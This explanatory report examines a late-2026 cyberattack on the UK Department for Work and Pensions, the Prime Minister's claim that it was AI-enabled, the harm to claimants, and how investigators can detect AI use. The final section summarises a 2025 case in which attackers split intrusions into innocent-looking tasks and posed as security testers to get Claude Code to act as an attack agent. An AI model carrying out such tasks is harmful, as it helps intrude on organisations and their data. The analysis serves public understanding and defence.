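# The November 2026 cyberattack on the UK Department for Work and Pensions and Andy Burnham's statement that it was AI-enabled

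## Who are the people and bodies involved, and what can “AI-enabled” mean?

In late November 2026 the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, shut down online services because of a cyberattack. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the attack was "AI-enabled". He did not say what the AI had done, and the government had not named a suspect by the next day, as Martin reported in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (2026).

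### The department

The DWP spends more than any other government department. It spent £319.9 billion in the financial year 2025-26, 7% more than the year before, according to *Department for Work & Pensions 2025-26* (2026), an overview by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament. Of that, £311.2 billion went on pensions and benefits, and most of the rest paid for staff and other running costs.

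Nearly half of the benefit money goes on the State Pension, which cost £145.8 billion in 2025-26 according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Universal Credit, the means-tested payment for people of working age, cost £79.2 billion, up from £65.3 billion a year earlier, partly because the DWP had been moving people onto it from older benefits. Housing Benefit, which local councils pay on the department's behalf, cost another £12.2 billion.

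The Department for Work and Pensions' *DWP benefit statistics* (2026) reports that 24.3 million people were on at least one of sixteen benefits in August 2025. About 13.4 million of them had reached State Pension age, 10 million were of working age, and 860,000 were children receiving a disability benefit. Some 13.2 million people drew the State Pension, at an average of about £211 a week. Universal Credit had 8.3 million claimants by December 2025. Personal Independence Payment, for people with a disability or long-term illness, had 3.8 million in August, excluding Scotland, where the Scottish Government has taken over most disability benefits. The National Audit Office's overview gives a lower total of around 23 million people across Great Britain, probably because the two counts cover slightly different groups. Either total is roughly a third of the population.

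The DWP also relies on claimants to report changes in their circumstances promptly and accurately, because these changes can alter what they should receive. As a result, the department holds a great deal of personal data, and online accounts matter to claimants even when payments arrive on time. Universal Credit accounts were back by 3 December, with a warning that access might be intermittent, according to *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026).

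Criminals have long been interested in the DWP for its money. The National Audit Office describes benefit payments as open to organised crime as well as to fraud by individuals, and the department estimates that it overpaid £6.8 billion through fraud in 2025-26. Benefit fraud typically involves giving the department false information that its systems then process as designed, whereas in a cyberattack an intruder gets into those systems without permission and may want data or disruption more than a payment.

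### The ministers and the committee

Burnham had been Prime Minister for a little over four months, having taken office on 20 July 2026, the day Keir Starmer resigned. He had been Mayor of Greater Manchester for nine years before returning to Parliament that June, and had held cabinet posts before 2010, including Health Secretary. According to his official biography, *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), the Prime Minister answers for all government decisions and oversees the Civil Service. He could therefore speak about the defences of every department, not only the one under attack.

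The Work and Pensions Secretary, Pat McFadden, is responsible for the DWP. He kept his job when Burnham formed his cabinet, according to Xinhua's *British new PM Burnham forms new cabinet* (2026). In his own statement to the House of Commons on 30 November, McFadden said that his department believed the attack was deliberate and malicious, and that AI tools had enabled it.

Burnham was speaking elsewhere in Parliament that afternoon, to the Liaison Committee. Its members are the chairs of 32 Commons select committees, which are groups of MPs who examine the work of particular departments or subjects, and the chair of the Joint Committee on Human Rights. According to Wikipedia's *Liaison Committee (House of Commons of the United Kingdom)*, it is the only Commons committee that questions the Prime Minister, generally three times a year. The hearing was Burnham's first. The official transcript,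 the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), lists fifteen members present and 71 questions. Dame Meg Hillier, in the chair, opened with the DWP attack, then asked about advice to claimants. Liam Byrne then widened the discussion to AI in general, including the prospect of AI systems improving other AI systems.

### The technical bodies

The Department for Work and Pensions said in its first public notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026), published on 27 November, that it was working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre. The NCSC, run by Richard Horne, is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It advises organisations on how to protect themselves, helps with serious incidents, and receives reports of attacks from companies and public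 bodies. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre has the narrower job of coordinating the response to threats and incidents across government departments.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak set up when he was Prime Minister, is the government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Burnham read the Liaison Committee two passages from a letter that the institute had just sent him. The passages concern AI companies that use AI to build their next models, and the chance that AI abilities will grow faster than the means of controlling them. They do not mention the DWP. The letter is not a finding about the attack, though listeners could easily take it as one because the two came up within a few minutes of each other. The DWP did not name AISI among the bodies helping it to investigate.

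Martin notes that the government had not said which agency judged the attack to be AI-enabled. The NCSC is the most likely candidate, given its role in the investigation, but this is a guess. AISI may also have contributed without any public mention, since it knows more than most about what current models can do in a cyberattack.

### How an intrusion unfolds, and where AI can help

Most intrusions follow roughly the same stages. The attackers look for a way in, such as a flaw in internet-facing software, a stolen password, or an employee they can fool, and use it to gain access to a machine or an account. That machine or account rarely holds what they want, so they move through the network, working out how its parts connect and collecting more permissions. Then they copy data, damage it, or lock it and demand payment (ransomware). The stages overlap, and attackers often return to earlier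 ones. Defenders can interrupt them at any point, and an attack that stalls early may leave the data untouched.

Official statements about the DWP attack fit this sequence only loosely. ABC News' *UK's biggest-spending government department hit by a cyberattack* (2026) quotes the department describing "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems", which concerns entry. Burnham's assurance that there was no evidence of stolen personal data concerns the end of the sequence. Neither statement establishes whether the attackers got in or, if they did, how far they moved once inside.

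AI can help at every stage of an attack, though not equally, and the clearest case is the search for a way in. A model can read through large amounts of software and public information far faster than a person, so attackers can examine many more possible targets for the same effort. Horne warned of this earlier in November, when he said AI would let attackers find and exploit weaknesses "at a scale that was once unimaginable". To gain access, attackers can have a model write code or draft a message that reads as if a colleague had sent it. Inside a network, a model can help them understand unfamiliar systems and suggest what to try next, so they work faster and defenders have less time to notice them. Once attackers have copied a large number of files, a model can pick out the valuable ones.

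Skilled people did all of these things before AI could. AI first changes how much work a given group can get through and how quickly. The weaknesses the group exploits may be old. Horne spoke of "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", and according to Martin, the NCSC stressed that the AI-assisted attacks it was seeing did not exploit new weaknesses. So "AI-enabled" does not imply that the attackers found a weakness nobody could have known about.

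### Assisted and agentic attacks

An AI-enabled attack is any cyberattack in which AI tools did some of the work. This broad category includes two quite different arrangements.

In an AI-assisted attack, people decide each step and use AI for particular tasks. For example, an attacker might ask a model to look for flaws in a piece of software, then decide what to do with the answer. In an agentic attack, a person gives an AI system a goal, and the system carries out a chain of steps itself, using the result of each step to choose the next. It may run for hours with little human direction. The same model can be used in both kinds of attack.

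An attack can fall anywhere between AI-assisted and agentic. A person might let the system run and step in only for a few large decisions. Or the attackers might have an agent find a way in and then take over by hand, which would make the attack agentic at one stage and AI-assisted at the others. A useful account of any real attack would therefore describe each stage separately, because a single label loses most of the detail.

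The difference matters in practice because an agentic attack can move faster than a human-run one and in many places at once, which leaves defenders less time to react. Even with good tools, people running an attack have to read, think and sleep. Attackers using an agent may also need less expertise. To use AI for separate tasks, they have to know which tasks matter and in what order, but a capable agent supplies some of that knowledge itself. Burnham's answer left open whether the DWP attack was agentic or the work of a competent gang that had used a model to tidy up its code. An agentic attack would be stronger evidence of how defences need to change.

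The word "enabled" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the attack could not have happened in anything like the same form without AI, or only that the attackers used AI for some of the work and might have succeeded anyway. Showing that they used AI would establish only the second, weaker meaning. Attacks can meet that standard fairly easily, and nearly all of them may do so before long, because AI is becoming an ordinary part of writing software and criminals can use the same coding assistants as everyone else.

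The people at the hearing did not distinguish between the terms either. In her second question, Hillier spoke of "this very worrying AI attack", which sounds as if an AI acted alone. A few minutes later, Burnham mentioned "AI-assisted" attacks reported to the NCSC and gave no sign that he meant to exclude agentic ones. It would be a mistake to treat either phrase as a technical classification.

### Whether, how and who

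Whether the DWP attackers used AI, how they used it, and who they were (known as attribution) are separate questions, and investigators can answer any one without answering the others. They might see activity too fast for a person and conclude that AI was involved, without learning which system it was or who started it. They might also trace an attack to a known group through its servers or habits, but never find out whether the group's members wrote their own code.

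Evidence of AI use does little by itself to narrow the list of suspects. Criminals and states, including China and Russia, increasingly use AI in their cyber operations, as Horne said in November. Some capable models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines. If anything, AI makes attribution harder, because an attack that once required the skill or staff of a well-funded team may now be possible for many other attackers.

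Knowing which AI system the attackers used, and not just that they used one, could help to identify them. If they used a commercial model on a company's servers, that company may hold records of the requests, which could lead to an account and perhaps a person. If they ran an open-weight model themselves, its developer would have no such records.

By 1 December ministers had said that the attack was AI-enabled, but not who was responsible. McFadden called it deliberate and malicious, which suggests that somebody intended it. That makes an accident less likely, as well as an AI agent straying into the DWP's systems while doing another job. But his description fits a foreign state, a ransomware gang and a lone hacker equally well.

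## What happened to the DWP's systems, and what did claimants lose?

The DWP detected the attack late on Thursday 26 November 2026 and took online pension and benefit services offline as a precaution. Regular payments continued, but people could not make new claims or report changes online. Universal Credit accounts came back online on 2 December. On 3 December the department was still restoring the other services and had given no date for finishing.

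### Timeline

- Thursday 26 November: The department noticed "unusual activity" and its public portal went down, according to ThreatRoundup's *DWP Confirms It Was a Cyber-Attack as the Benefits Portal Stays Dark* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Guardian.
- Friday 27 November: At 08:11 the DWP published a notice about the disruption on GOV.UK, the government's website. Staff regained their internal systems during the day.
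- Saturday 28 November: The DWP confirmed that the incident was a cyberattack. Several services were still offline.
- Sunday 29 November: The outage went into a third day. The Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, told Sky News that attacks on government departments could become "potentially more frequent", according to The News International's *UK senior minister warns of risk of more cyber-attacks* (2026).
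- Monday 30 November: The DWP put 600 extra staff on its phone lines, according to Semblen's *UK DWP cyber-attack* (2026), a digest of press coverage that credits the BBC and The Guardian. McFadden made his statement to the Commons, and Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the attack was AI-enabled.
- Tuesday 1 December: Online services were still down, Martin reported.
- Wednesday 2 December: Universal Credit's online platform came back. Online services for pensions and Personal Independence Payment (PIP) did not.
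- Thursday 3 December: Lilian Greenwood, answering an MP's written question for the department, said it was still working to bring services up as quickly as was safe. Her reply appears in UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

### Thursday or Friday

Some accounts date the attack to Thursday and others to Friday. ABC News reported that the DWP first detected it on Thursday night, and Semblen attributes that timing to the department. The charity Citizens Advice also gives Thursday 26 November in *If you’ve been affected by the DWP cyber attack*. But Hillier asked Burnham about the attack "on Friday", and Greenwood's written answer repeats the Friday date from the question it answered.

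The evidence better supports Thursday as the date of detection. MPs probably used Friday because the public found out that day. The attack may have begun on Wednesday 25 November or well before, because intruders often go unnoticed for a while.

Sources differ on when services went down. ThreatRoundup reports that the portal went down on Thursday, while Semblen lists the shutdown under Friday. In its notice at 08:11 on Friday, the Department for Work and Pensions said it had already taken some services offline, so at least part of the shutdown happened overnight or earlier. The department may have closed services in stages, in which case both dates could be right.

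### From "incident" to "cyberattack"

The department at first announced "temporary disruption" caused by a "cyber incident affecting our systems". It used the same term in an emailed statement that morning and did not disclose what kind of incident it was, according to *British government takes services offline following ‘cyber incident’* (Martin, 2026). A cyber incident can happen without an attacker. In July 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers around the world.

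Few people seem to have assumed that this was a fault. On the Friday, the Prime Minister's office did not rule out a hack. David Knott, the government's former chief technology officer, told the BBC he had a "strong suspicion" that it was an attack, according to Semblen. McFadden called it "a serious cyber incident" and said he could not yet say more about the cause, according to Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026).

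On Saturday 28 November, the DWP described an attempt to gain unauthorised access to its systems but did not say whether the attempt had succeeded.

The department probably suspected an attack from the start. Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that it had followed "a well-rehearsed plan" and taken services offline to protect people's personal data. That would be a strange response to an ordinary fault, which is unlikely to put data at risk of theft. The language on Friday may have been cautious because a day and a half was too short a time to confirm the suspicion.

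### What stopped and what came back

Citizens Advice lists nine benefits whose online systems people might not be able to reach:

- Universal Credit
- new style Jobseeker's Allowance
- new style Employment and Support Allowance
- State Pension
- Pension Credit
- PIP
- Disability Living Allowance
- Attendance Allowance
- Carer's Allowance

The attack also affected Tell Us Once, which lets a bereaved family report a death to several parts of government at once. Families need a reference number to use it, and the number expires. Citizens Advice told them to keep trying online, and to ask the registrar for a new number if theirs had expired. If the report is delayed, the DWP may keep paying the dead person's pension and later ask for the money back.

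Universal Credit was the largest of the online services to fail. Inquisitr, citing The Independent, reported that the benefit's 8.4 million claimants could not reach their online journals. Claimants use the journal to report changes and, if they are self-employed, their earnings. Losing access did not necessarily harm all of them, because those with nothing to report that week may hardly have noticed the outage.

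ThreatRoundup reported that internal staff systems came back first, on Friday. This also mattered to claimants, because staff can do little for callers whose records they cannot open.

Universal Credit only partly returned on 2 December. *Universal Credit Website Back Online* (Carter, 2026) reports that people could log in and start a claim, but the department still could not check new claimants' identity documents online. Staff had to do those checks by phone or in person at a jobcentre. The DWP called the relaunch an important step in a "careful and phased recovery".

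### Payments

The DWP said from its first notice that regular benefit and pension payments would continue as normal. Inquisitr puts these payments at about 2.5 million a day.

The payments that arrived on Friday 27 November are weak evidence that the payment systems had survived. According to Semblen, DWP insiders told The Guardian that the department would already have sent that day's money earlier in the week. Most UK benefits are paid through Bacs, a bank transfer system that takes three working days, so money due on Friday would normally have entered it on Wednesday, before anyone had detected an attack. On Tuesday 1 December, Martin reported that pension and welfare payments were still being made. On the same schedule, payments due that day would have entered Bacs on Friday, after the shutdown. This is better evidence that the DWP could pay people without its public website, unless it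 had prepared those payments unusually far ahead.

McFadden told the Commons on 30 November that any missed payments in recent days had nothing to do with the attack, Carter reported. This is plausible, because with 2.5 million payments a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would leave 250 people a day without their money, and some of them would blame the attack. But McFadden was speaking for the department under attack, only four days after it had detected the problem. Citizens Advice told anyone missing a payment to call the DWP, whatever the cause.

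Some payments that arrived on time may also have been wrong. Universal Credit claimants who had lost hours at work, or whose rent had gone up, may have received too little if they could not get through to report the change. Others will have received too much, which the DWP usually recovers later.

### New claims and missed appointments

People who needed to start a claim were worse off than those already being paid. Once the system was working again, they could ask the department to backdate claims for most benefits to the day they first tried to apply. Citizens Advice told people to try every day and keep a note of each attempt. This leaves claimants to show that they tried, and someone who sensibly waited after seeing on the news that the site was down might have no record of an attempt.

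Backdating also does not give claimants any money during the outage. New Universal Credit claimants usually wait about five weeks for their first payment even without an outage. Anyone who could not make a claim that week had to wait longer, and may have had to borrow or go without.

Claims for PIP, Disability Living Allowance and Attendance Allowance, which are for people with a disability or a long-term health condition, cannot be backdated. People could still claim them by phone, and Citizens Advice told those who could not get through to write down when they had called and how long they had waited. Such a note could support a complaint, but it does not give the claimant a right to an earlier start date.

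On 3 December Peters reported that the DWP had promised nobody would lose money because of anything they could not do while Universal Credit was down. The department can keep that promise for Universal Credit by backdating claims. It would be harder to keep for someone who gave up on a busy phone line and claimed PIP a week late. If anyone has permanently lost benefit money because of the attack, it is most likely people in that position.

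The phone lines were also the main alternative for everyone else. The Universal Credit helpline normally opens from 8am to 6pm on weekdays. Unless the DWP extended those hours, claimants had neither a website nor a helpline from Friday evening until Monday morning, when the 600 extra staff started. Even if all 600 had worked only on Universal Credit, there would have been one for every 14,000 claimants.

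The DWP also said it would not sanction people who missed an appointment or could not update their details because of the attack. A sanction is a benefit cut for failing to do something the claimant agreed to do, such as meeting a work coach. Without the DWP's promise, some claimants could have lost money for missing tasks they could not see.

As for the cost to the department itself, Greenwood told UK Parliament on 3 December that it had not made an estimate.

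### Personal data

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee that there was no evidence "at this point" that personal data had been taken. Asked what claimants should do, he went slightly further and said "we think" people's data had been protected. By 1 December the DWP was saying it had "no evidence of customer data loss", Martin reported, but some of the affected systems held personal information.

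None of this shows that the data is safe. To establish that, investigators would have to work out which accounts and machines the attackers used, what those could open, and whether anything left the network. They rely heavily on logs, which may be incomplete, and a careful intruder may try to delete them. In the first days after an attack, organisations often say they have no evidence of theft, and some later find it.

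The wording is also quite narrow. An intruder could read claimants' records on screen without copying them, which might leave no sign of "loss", but UK data protection law would still treat that unauthorised access as a breach. The phrase "customer data" also leaves out the department's own employees, whose details it must also hold.

A serious breach would matter a great deal because the DWP holds the bank details it uses to pay people. It also holds medical evidence from some PIP claims, and people can't change their medical history after a breach the way they can change a bank account.

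Carter reported that on 2 December the department still said it had no evidence of customer data loss, and that the NCSC and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre were still investigating. The DWP also warned claimants about scammers, who can profit from such an attack without stolen data. Millions of people were expecting to hear from the department, so a fake text asking them to confirm their bank details would have looked more believable than usual. The DWP says it never asks for bank details by text or email.

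### Other departments and the search for a culprit

Downing Street said on Friday 27 November that there was no evidence that a "malicious actor" had targeted other government departments, ABC News reported. This was less than a day after the DWP detected the incident, and before it confirmed that the incident was an attack. Other departments are unlikely to have had time to search their own systems thoroughly, so the statement probably means that none of them had raised an alarm.

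No group had claimed the attack by 29 November, according to ThreatRoundup. Ransomware gangs often publicise their victims to pressure them, but usually only after stealing something or while waiting for payment, so a few days of silence does not rule them out. States rarely claim their attacks. On 2 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was not known whether a state was behind the attack, according to Semblen. He also suggested that people might consider opening a second bank account to "add a bit of resilience". A second account could help people if their bank were attacked, but it would not replace a benefit payment that the DWP had failed to send.

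## What exactly did Burnham say about AI, and how firmly?

Burnham began his first answer to the Liaison Committee on 30 November by saying that what officials had seen of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. A few sentences later, he said the government was "confirming" that the attack was AI-enabled. He said nothing in between to explain why he had become more certain, and other official statements that day were more cautious.

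### One answer, two claims

In her opening question, Hillier asked whether Burnham had any more information about the "terrible attack" on the DWP, but did not mention AI. According to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's transcript, he called it a serious incident, left most of the detail to McFadden, and said investigations had gone on over the weekend. He then cited "the speed and nature of the activity we observed when the attack became apparent", which he said "does indicate that this was an attack enabled using AI tools".

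This is an inference, and Burnham briefly gave his grounds for it. He also limited it to the activity officials saw "when the attack became apparent", which means after they had noticed something wrong. That may not include how the attackers first got in, or anything they did before Thursday night.

Burnham then described the department's rehearsed plan, the lack of evidence of stolen data, and the work to restore services. He said an urgent investigation would look for the cause, and added, "as I say, we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack".

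"As I say" implies that Burnham thought he was repeating himself, but "confirming" is a stronger word than "indicate". Confirming something usually means checking it and finding that it is true. Press officers also use the word when a government says something officially for the first time, whatever the evidence. Burnham probably meant it in this weaker sense, since he offered no new evidence and investigators had had less than four days. If so, he was announcing the government's view, and "does indicate" better describes how strong the evidence was, though few listeners would have made that distinction.

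Burnham's choice of words could affect whether he has to correct his statement later. Under the Ministerial Code, ministers should correct any mistake in what they tell Parliament as soon as they can. If the investigation found that the attackers had not used AI, Burnham would have to correct "we are confirming", but he could defend "does indicate" as a fair reading of early evidence.

The transcript seems to be lightly edited. *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Burnham calling the attack a "serious, serious incident", but the transcript has "serious" only once. Parliamentary editors often remove such repetition. The sentence about speed and nature is the same in both.

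### The follow-up questions

Hillier next asked what advice he had for claimants. Burnham told them not to worry, and his answer did not depend on the attackers having used AI. He did not comment on Hillier's description of the incident as an "AI attack".

Byrne then asked how the government would improve the country's defences against AI-enabled attacks, and what it would do about AI systems that were advancing faster than anyone could make them safe. Byrne described AI as a "new toolkit" for criminals and hostile states, so he seemed to have human attackers in mind. Burnham's reply was mostly about AI in general, and he set out four principles for international rules. He mentioned the DWP again only when introducing a figure for the rise in AI-assisted attacks during November, which he said "does relate to the DWP". He did not say whether that figure included the DWP attack.

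Neither Hillier nor Byrne asked in these questions how the government knew that the attackers had used AI. They may have expected McFadden to explain, because Burnham had told them that the Work and Pensions Secretary would give more detail that afternoon.

### How other officials put it

At 15:14 the same day, Downing Street published *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a long press release about AI safety. Towards the end, it reports Burnham as saying that investigators had not finished their work, but that "the speed and nature of the attack suggested it was enabled by AI tools". This is softer than both of his claims to the committee, although it summarises his own remarks.

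Officials usually draft releases like this before a minister speaks, so the government had most likely agreed on a cautious line and Burnham went beyond it when he said "confirming". Downing Street could instead have retreated from the word after hearing it, but this seems less likely because the release appeared so early in the afternoon.

McFadden later told the Commons, "We believe that this was a deliberate and malicious attack enabled by AI tools," according to *UK PM Andy Burnham says AI tools enabled the DWP benefits hack* (Constantin, 2026). "We believe" leaves some room for error, but McFadden was stating a conclusion, whereas Downing Street described only what the evidence suggested.

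McFadden also applied "we believe" to the whole sentence, including the claim that the attack was deliberate. The department had already confirmed on Saturday that it was, according to *Cyber attacks could become more frequent, minister warns after DWP incident* (McKeon, 2026). The phrase may therefore have been a habit of speech, and is only weak evidence that he had doubts about AI's role.

| Speaker or document | Wording on AI | Strength |
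|---|---|---|
| Burnham, later in his first answer, 30 November | "we are confirming" | Strongest: presented as fact |
| McFadden, 30 November | "We believe" | Strong: a conclusion, stated as a belief |
| Burnham, earlier in the same answer | "does indicate" | Moderate: an inference from what officials saw |
| Prime Minister's Office, 30 November | "suggested" | Weakest: a tentative inference |
| DWP notice, updated 29 November | No mention of AI | None |

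The order of the middle rows is debatable. KBY Technologies' *DWP and Canada AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026), an article on a technology company's site, describes McFadden as going further than Burnham, but Martin wrote that other government statements had not confirmed AI involvement. Both comparisons are reasonable because they draw on different parts of what Burnham said. KBY Technologies took its account of Burnham from The Register, a technology news site, and mentions only his remark about speed and nature, while Martin quoted both of his claims.

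The DWP's public notice did not mention AI. On the evening of 1 December, more than a day after McFadden's statement, KBY Technologies reported that the department had last updated the notice on 29 November. The omission is probably weak evidence of what investigators thought, because the notice was mainly for claimants, who needed to know whether they would be paid, not what software the attackers had used. But the notice also said investigators were still working out "whether any information has been accessed or removed". So when Burnham said "confirming", the government did not yet know what the attackers had managed to do.

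None of these statements included a probability. British intelligence analysts use a standard scale on which "likely" means a chance of roughly 55 to 75 per cent and "almost certain" means at least 95 per cent. If a minister had said "highly likely", the public would have had a much better idea of the government's confidence than they got from "confirming" and "suggested".

On the same day, Canada's government said that unauthorised activity on its own networks "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools", as KBY Technologies quotes it. KBY Technologies considers this more careful than the British wording. It is more careful than "we are confirming", but hardly more so than "suggested". The Canadian statement is also clearer about the role of AI, because it describes attackers using tools, while "AI-enabled attack" does not specify who or what was in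 charge.

### After 30 November

No official appears to have strengthened, qualified or withdrawn the AI claim by 7 December. Greenwood did not mention AI in two written answers for the DWP that month, both published on UK Parliament's website. On 3 December, she called the attack a "cyber incident" in reply to the question about its cost. On 7 December, she referred to "suspicious activity within our systems" in an answer to Plaid Cymru MP Ann Davies.

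Davies had asked how the attack affected self-employed people. Greenwood said they had been unable to report their monthly earnings online, so the department asked them to go to a jobcentre or had a case manager phone them. She had little reason to bring up AI, so her silence about it is not evidence of a retreat from Burnham's statement.

### What officials left out

The official statements of 30 November left five basic questions unanswered:

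- **Which tools the attackers used.** Ministers did not name a model or a product, or say what kind of tool it was. A chatbot that writes code and a system that searches networks for weaknesses would both count as "AI tools".
- **At which stage they used them.** Burnham described activity that officials saw once the attack was apparent, but did not link the AI to getting in, moving around or copying data. Greenwood's later phrase "within our systems" suggests that the attackers did get inside, though she may not have chosen it with that question in mind.
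- **Whether people or an AI agent ran the attack.** The word "tools" fits human attackers a little better. Burnham was also warning that afternoon about losing control of AI, so he would have had good reason to mention an agent if he had known of one. This is a weak argument, because he might have kept such a detail back for security reasons or not yet known it.
- **Which agency made the judgement.** Burnham and McFadden both said "we", which could mean the DWP, the NCSC or the government as a whole.
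- **Who was responsible.** McFadden declined to name an attacker and said that attribution would take time, Constantin reported.

McFadden also would not promise to publish full details later. Some of these answers may exist inside government already.

### How the press reported it

Several headlines used "confirm", including Faisal's and The News International's *Andy Burnham unveils AI safety principles after confirming DWP cyberattack was AI-enabled* (2026). This was a fair report of what Burnham had said, but it left out his more cautious claim. The News International's article opens with that claim, that the attackers had "likely" used AI tools, so people who read only the headline would have come away with a firmer impression.

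Other outlets changed the meaning in smaller ways. Constantin wrote that AI tools had "helped hackers", which suggests that people ran the attack. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), reported Burnham as saying there was evidence that AI had "assisted" the attack. "Evidence" matches "does indicate" well, but Burnham had said "enabled", and "assisted" also implies human attackers if read in its technical sense.

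Faisal went well beyond the transcript. He wrote that the government had for the first time "formally attributed" a major attack on a department to AI tools, although ministers had not attributed the attack to anyone. He also wrote that Burnham had cited the "speed and scale" of the attack, although he quoted the correct phrase, "speed and nature", in the next sentence. The error matters because a very large attack might be a sign of automation, and Burnham had said nothing about scale.

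KBY Technologies was more sceptical. It classed the use of AI as "stated, not shown" and noted that neither the British nor the Canadian government had published technical evidence. But its opening paragraph says that the UK had attributed the attack to "AI-enabled attackers", which could suggest that investigators knew something about who the attackers were.

The Straits Times put a short summary, labelled as AI-generated, above the Reuters story. The summary reported Burnham as saying only that AI "may already aid cyberattacks", which was weaker than anything he had said.

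Some outlets gave more prominence to Burnham's wider warning about AI than to the DWP attack. The Politics.co.uk article *Burnham* (Self, 2026) led with the Prime Minister's warning that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", and The Straits Times put AI's potential to outpace human control in its headline. Burnham had encouraged this by telling the committee, at the end of the answer in which he discussed the attack, that he had "something significant to say about AI".

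## How could investigators tell that an attack used AI?

The only reason Burnham gave the House of Commons Liaison Committee for thinking the attackers had used AI was "the speed and nature of the activity". Investigators can sometimes get much better evidence, but most of it is outside the victim's network, on the attackers' machines or with the company whose AI they used.

### Four kinds of evidence

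| Evidence, strongest first | Who can see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Account records at an AI company | The company, and any police or intelligence agency that obtains them | They do not exist if the attackers ran an open-weight model themselves |
| Prompts, logs or access keys left behind | The victim, or whoever seizes the attackers' servers | Attackers can delete them or plant false ones |
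| The style of code or messages | The victim and the security firms it hires | Ordinary programmers and office workers use the same AI tools |
| The pace and timing of actions | The victim, and the NCSC if it sees the victim's logs | Ordinary scripts are fast too |

A company that runs a model on its own servers can usually see what a customer asked, what the model replied, and when. If the model was using other software, the company's records may also include the commands it ran and their results. These records are the best evidence for distinguishing an AI-assisted attack from an agentic one.

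The hard part is connecting an account to a particular attack. The DWP could, for example, give an AI company the exact times of 50 commands the intruders ran, and the company could search for matching requests. Matching is much harder if the attackers spread their work over several accounts or companies. Companies also delete old records, so investigators need to ask quickly.

Attackers sometimes leave behind evidence that they used AI. Some malicious programs contact a language model while they run, and these may contain the prompts they send and an access key that identifies the account. A server the attackers used may hold an AI agent's working notes, such as its plans and lists of passwords. The order in the table is only a rough guide, because an agent's complete log from a seized server would be stronger evidence than a company's record of one vague question.

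Style is much weaker evidence. Models tend to write tidy code with a comment explaining each step, which is unusual in malicious code written in a hurry. But an attacker may have copied that code from an innocent programmer who used a coding assistant. Polished English in a fraudulent email was once a slightly useful clue, because many foreign gangs wrote badly, but now almost anyone can produce it. Even a correct judgement about style would show only that AI wrote something, and a person may still have run the whole attack.

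### How much speed proves

An intruder who acts faster than anyone can type is using automation, which could be either a script or an AI agent. Cyberattacks were fast long before language models existed. A scanner can check thousands of internet addresses in a minute, and a simple script can try stolen passwords all night.

The intruder's response to something unexpected is more revealing. A script follows steps written in advance, and it usually stops or moves on when it meets a system its author did not foresee. A person can adapt but needs time to read and think. An AI agent can read an unfamiliar error message and send a sensible correction within seconds, perhaps on dozens of machines at once. If the DWP's logs contain many exchanges like that, officials had good reason to suspect an agent. Burnham may have meant this by the "nature" of the activity, but the word is too vague to be sure.

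A clue is more useful the more strongly it is associated with AI-enabled attacks rather than others. As an invented example, suppose that half of 200 attacks are AI-enabled, and that investigators see a certain fast pattern in 80% of the AI-enabled attacks and 20% of the others. Of the 100 attacks with the pattern, 80 are AI-enabled, so an attack that shows it has an 80% chance of being AI-enabled. Now suppose that fast scripts are common and 60% of the other attacks show the pattern too. The chance then falls to 80 in 140, or about 57%, which is only slightly better than the 50% investigators started with.

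The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is that investigators should multiply their starting odds by the ratio between the two rates. The ratio is 4 in the first example (80% divided by 20%) and about 1.3 in the second. The starting odds matter as much as the ratio does:

| Chance of AI use before seeing the pattern (invented) | Chance afterwards, if 20% of other attacks show it | Chance afterwards, if 60% do |
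|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 80% | 57% |
| 90% | 97% | 92% |

The bottom row may be the closest to the DWP's situation, at least for the broad claim that AI tools did some of the work. Coding assistants are so widespread that an investigator could reasonably have given that claim a high probability before reading any logs. In that case Burnham was probably right, but the speed of the attack added little evidence for his claim.

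It is presumably less likely to begin with that an AI agent ran the attack than that the attackers used AI at all, so showing that an agent ran it takes stronger evidence. Speed is more relevant to whether an agent ran it, because an AI-assisted attack will often go at roughly a human pace. Burnham's stated reason therefore fits an agent better than a gang asking a chatbot for help, although his phrase "AI tools" suggests the gang. He could have been describing people who had a model write them a fast script, which would fit both his reason and his wording.

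Several weak clues together can be strong evidence. If investigators also found a style of code that is three times as common in AI-enabled attacks as in other attacks, the 57% in the example would rise to 80%. But this calculation assumes that the clues are independent, and they may not be. An attacker who downloaded a fast scanning tool that an honest programmer had written with AI would produce both clues without using AI.

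### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the investigators had account records. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, detected a campaign that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of them. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002, and spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them.

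The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary security software such as network scanners and password crackers. People chose the targets, and the framework split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Account records can be hard to interpret partly because a company may have to piece together many innocent-looking requests before it sees an attack. Anthropic caught these attacks only after they had gone on for some time.

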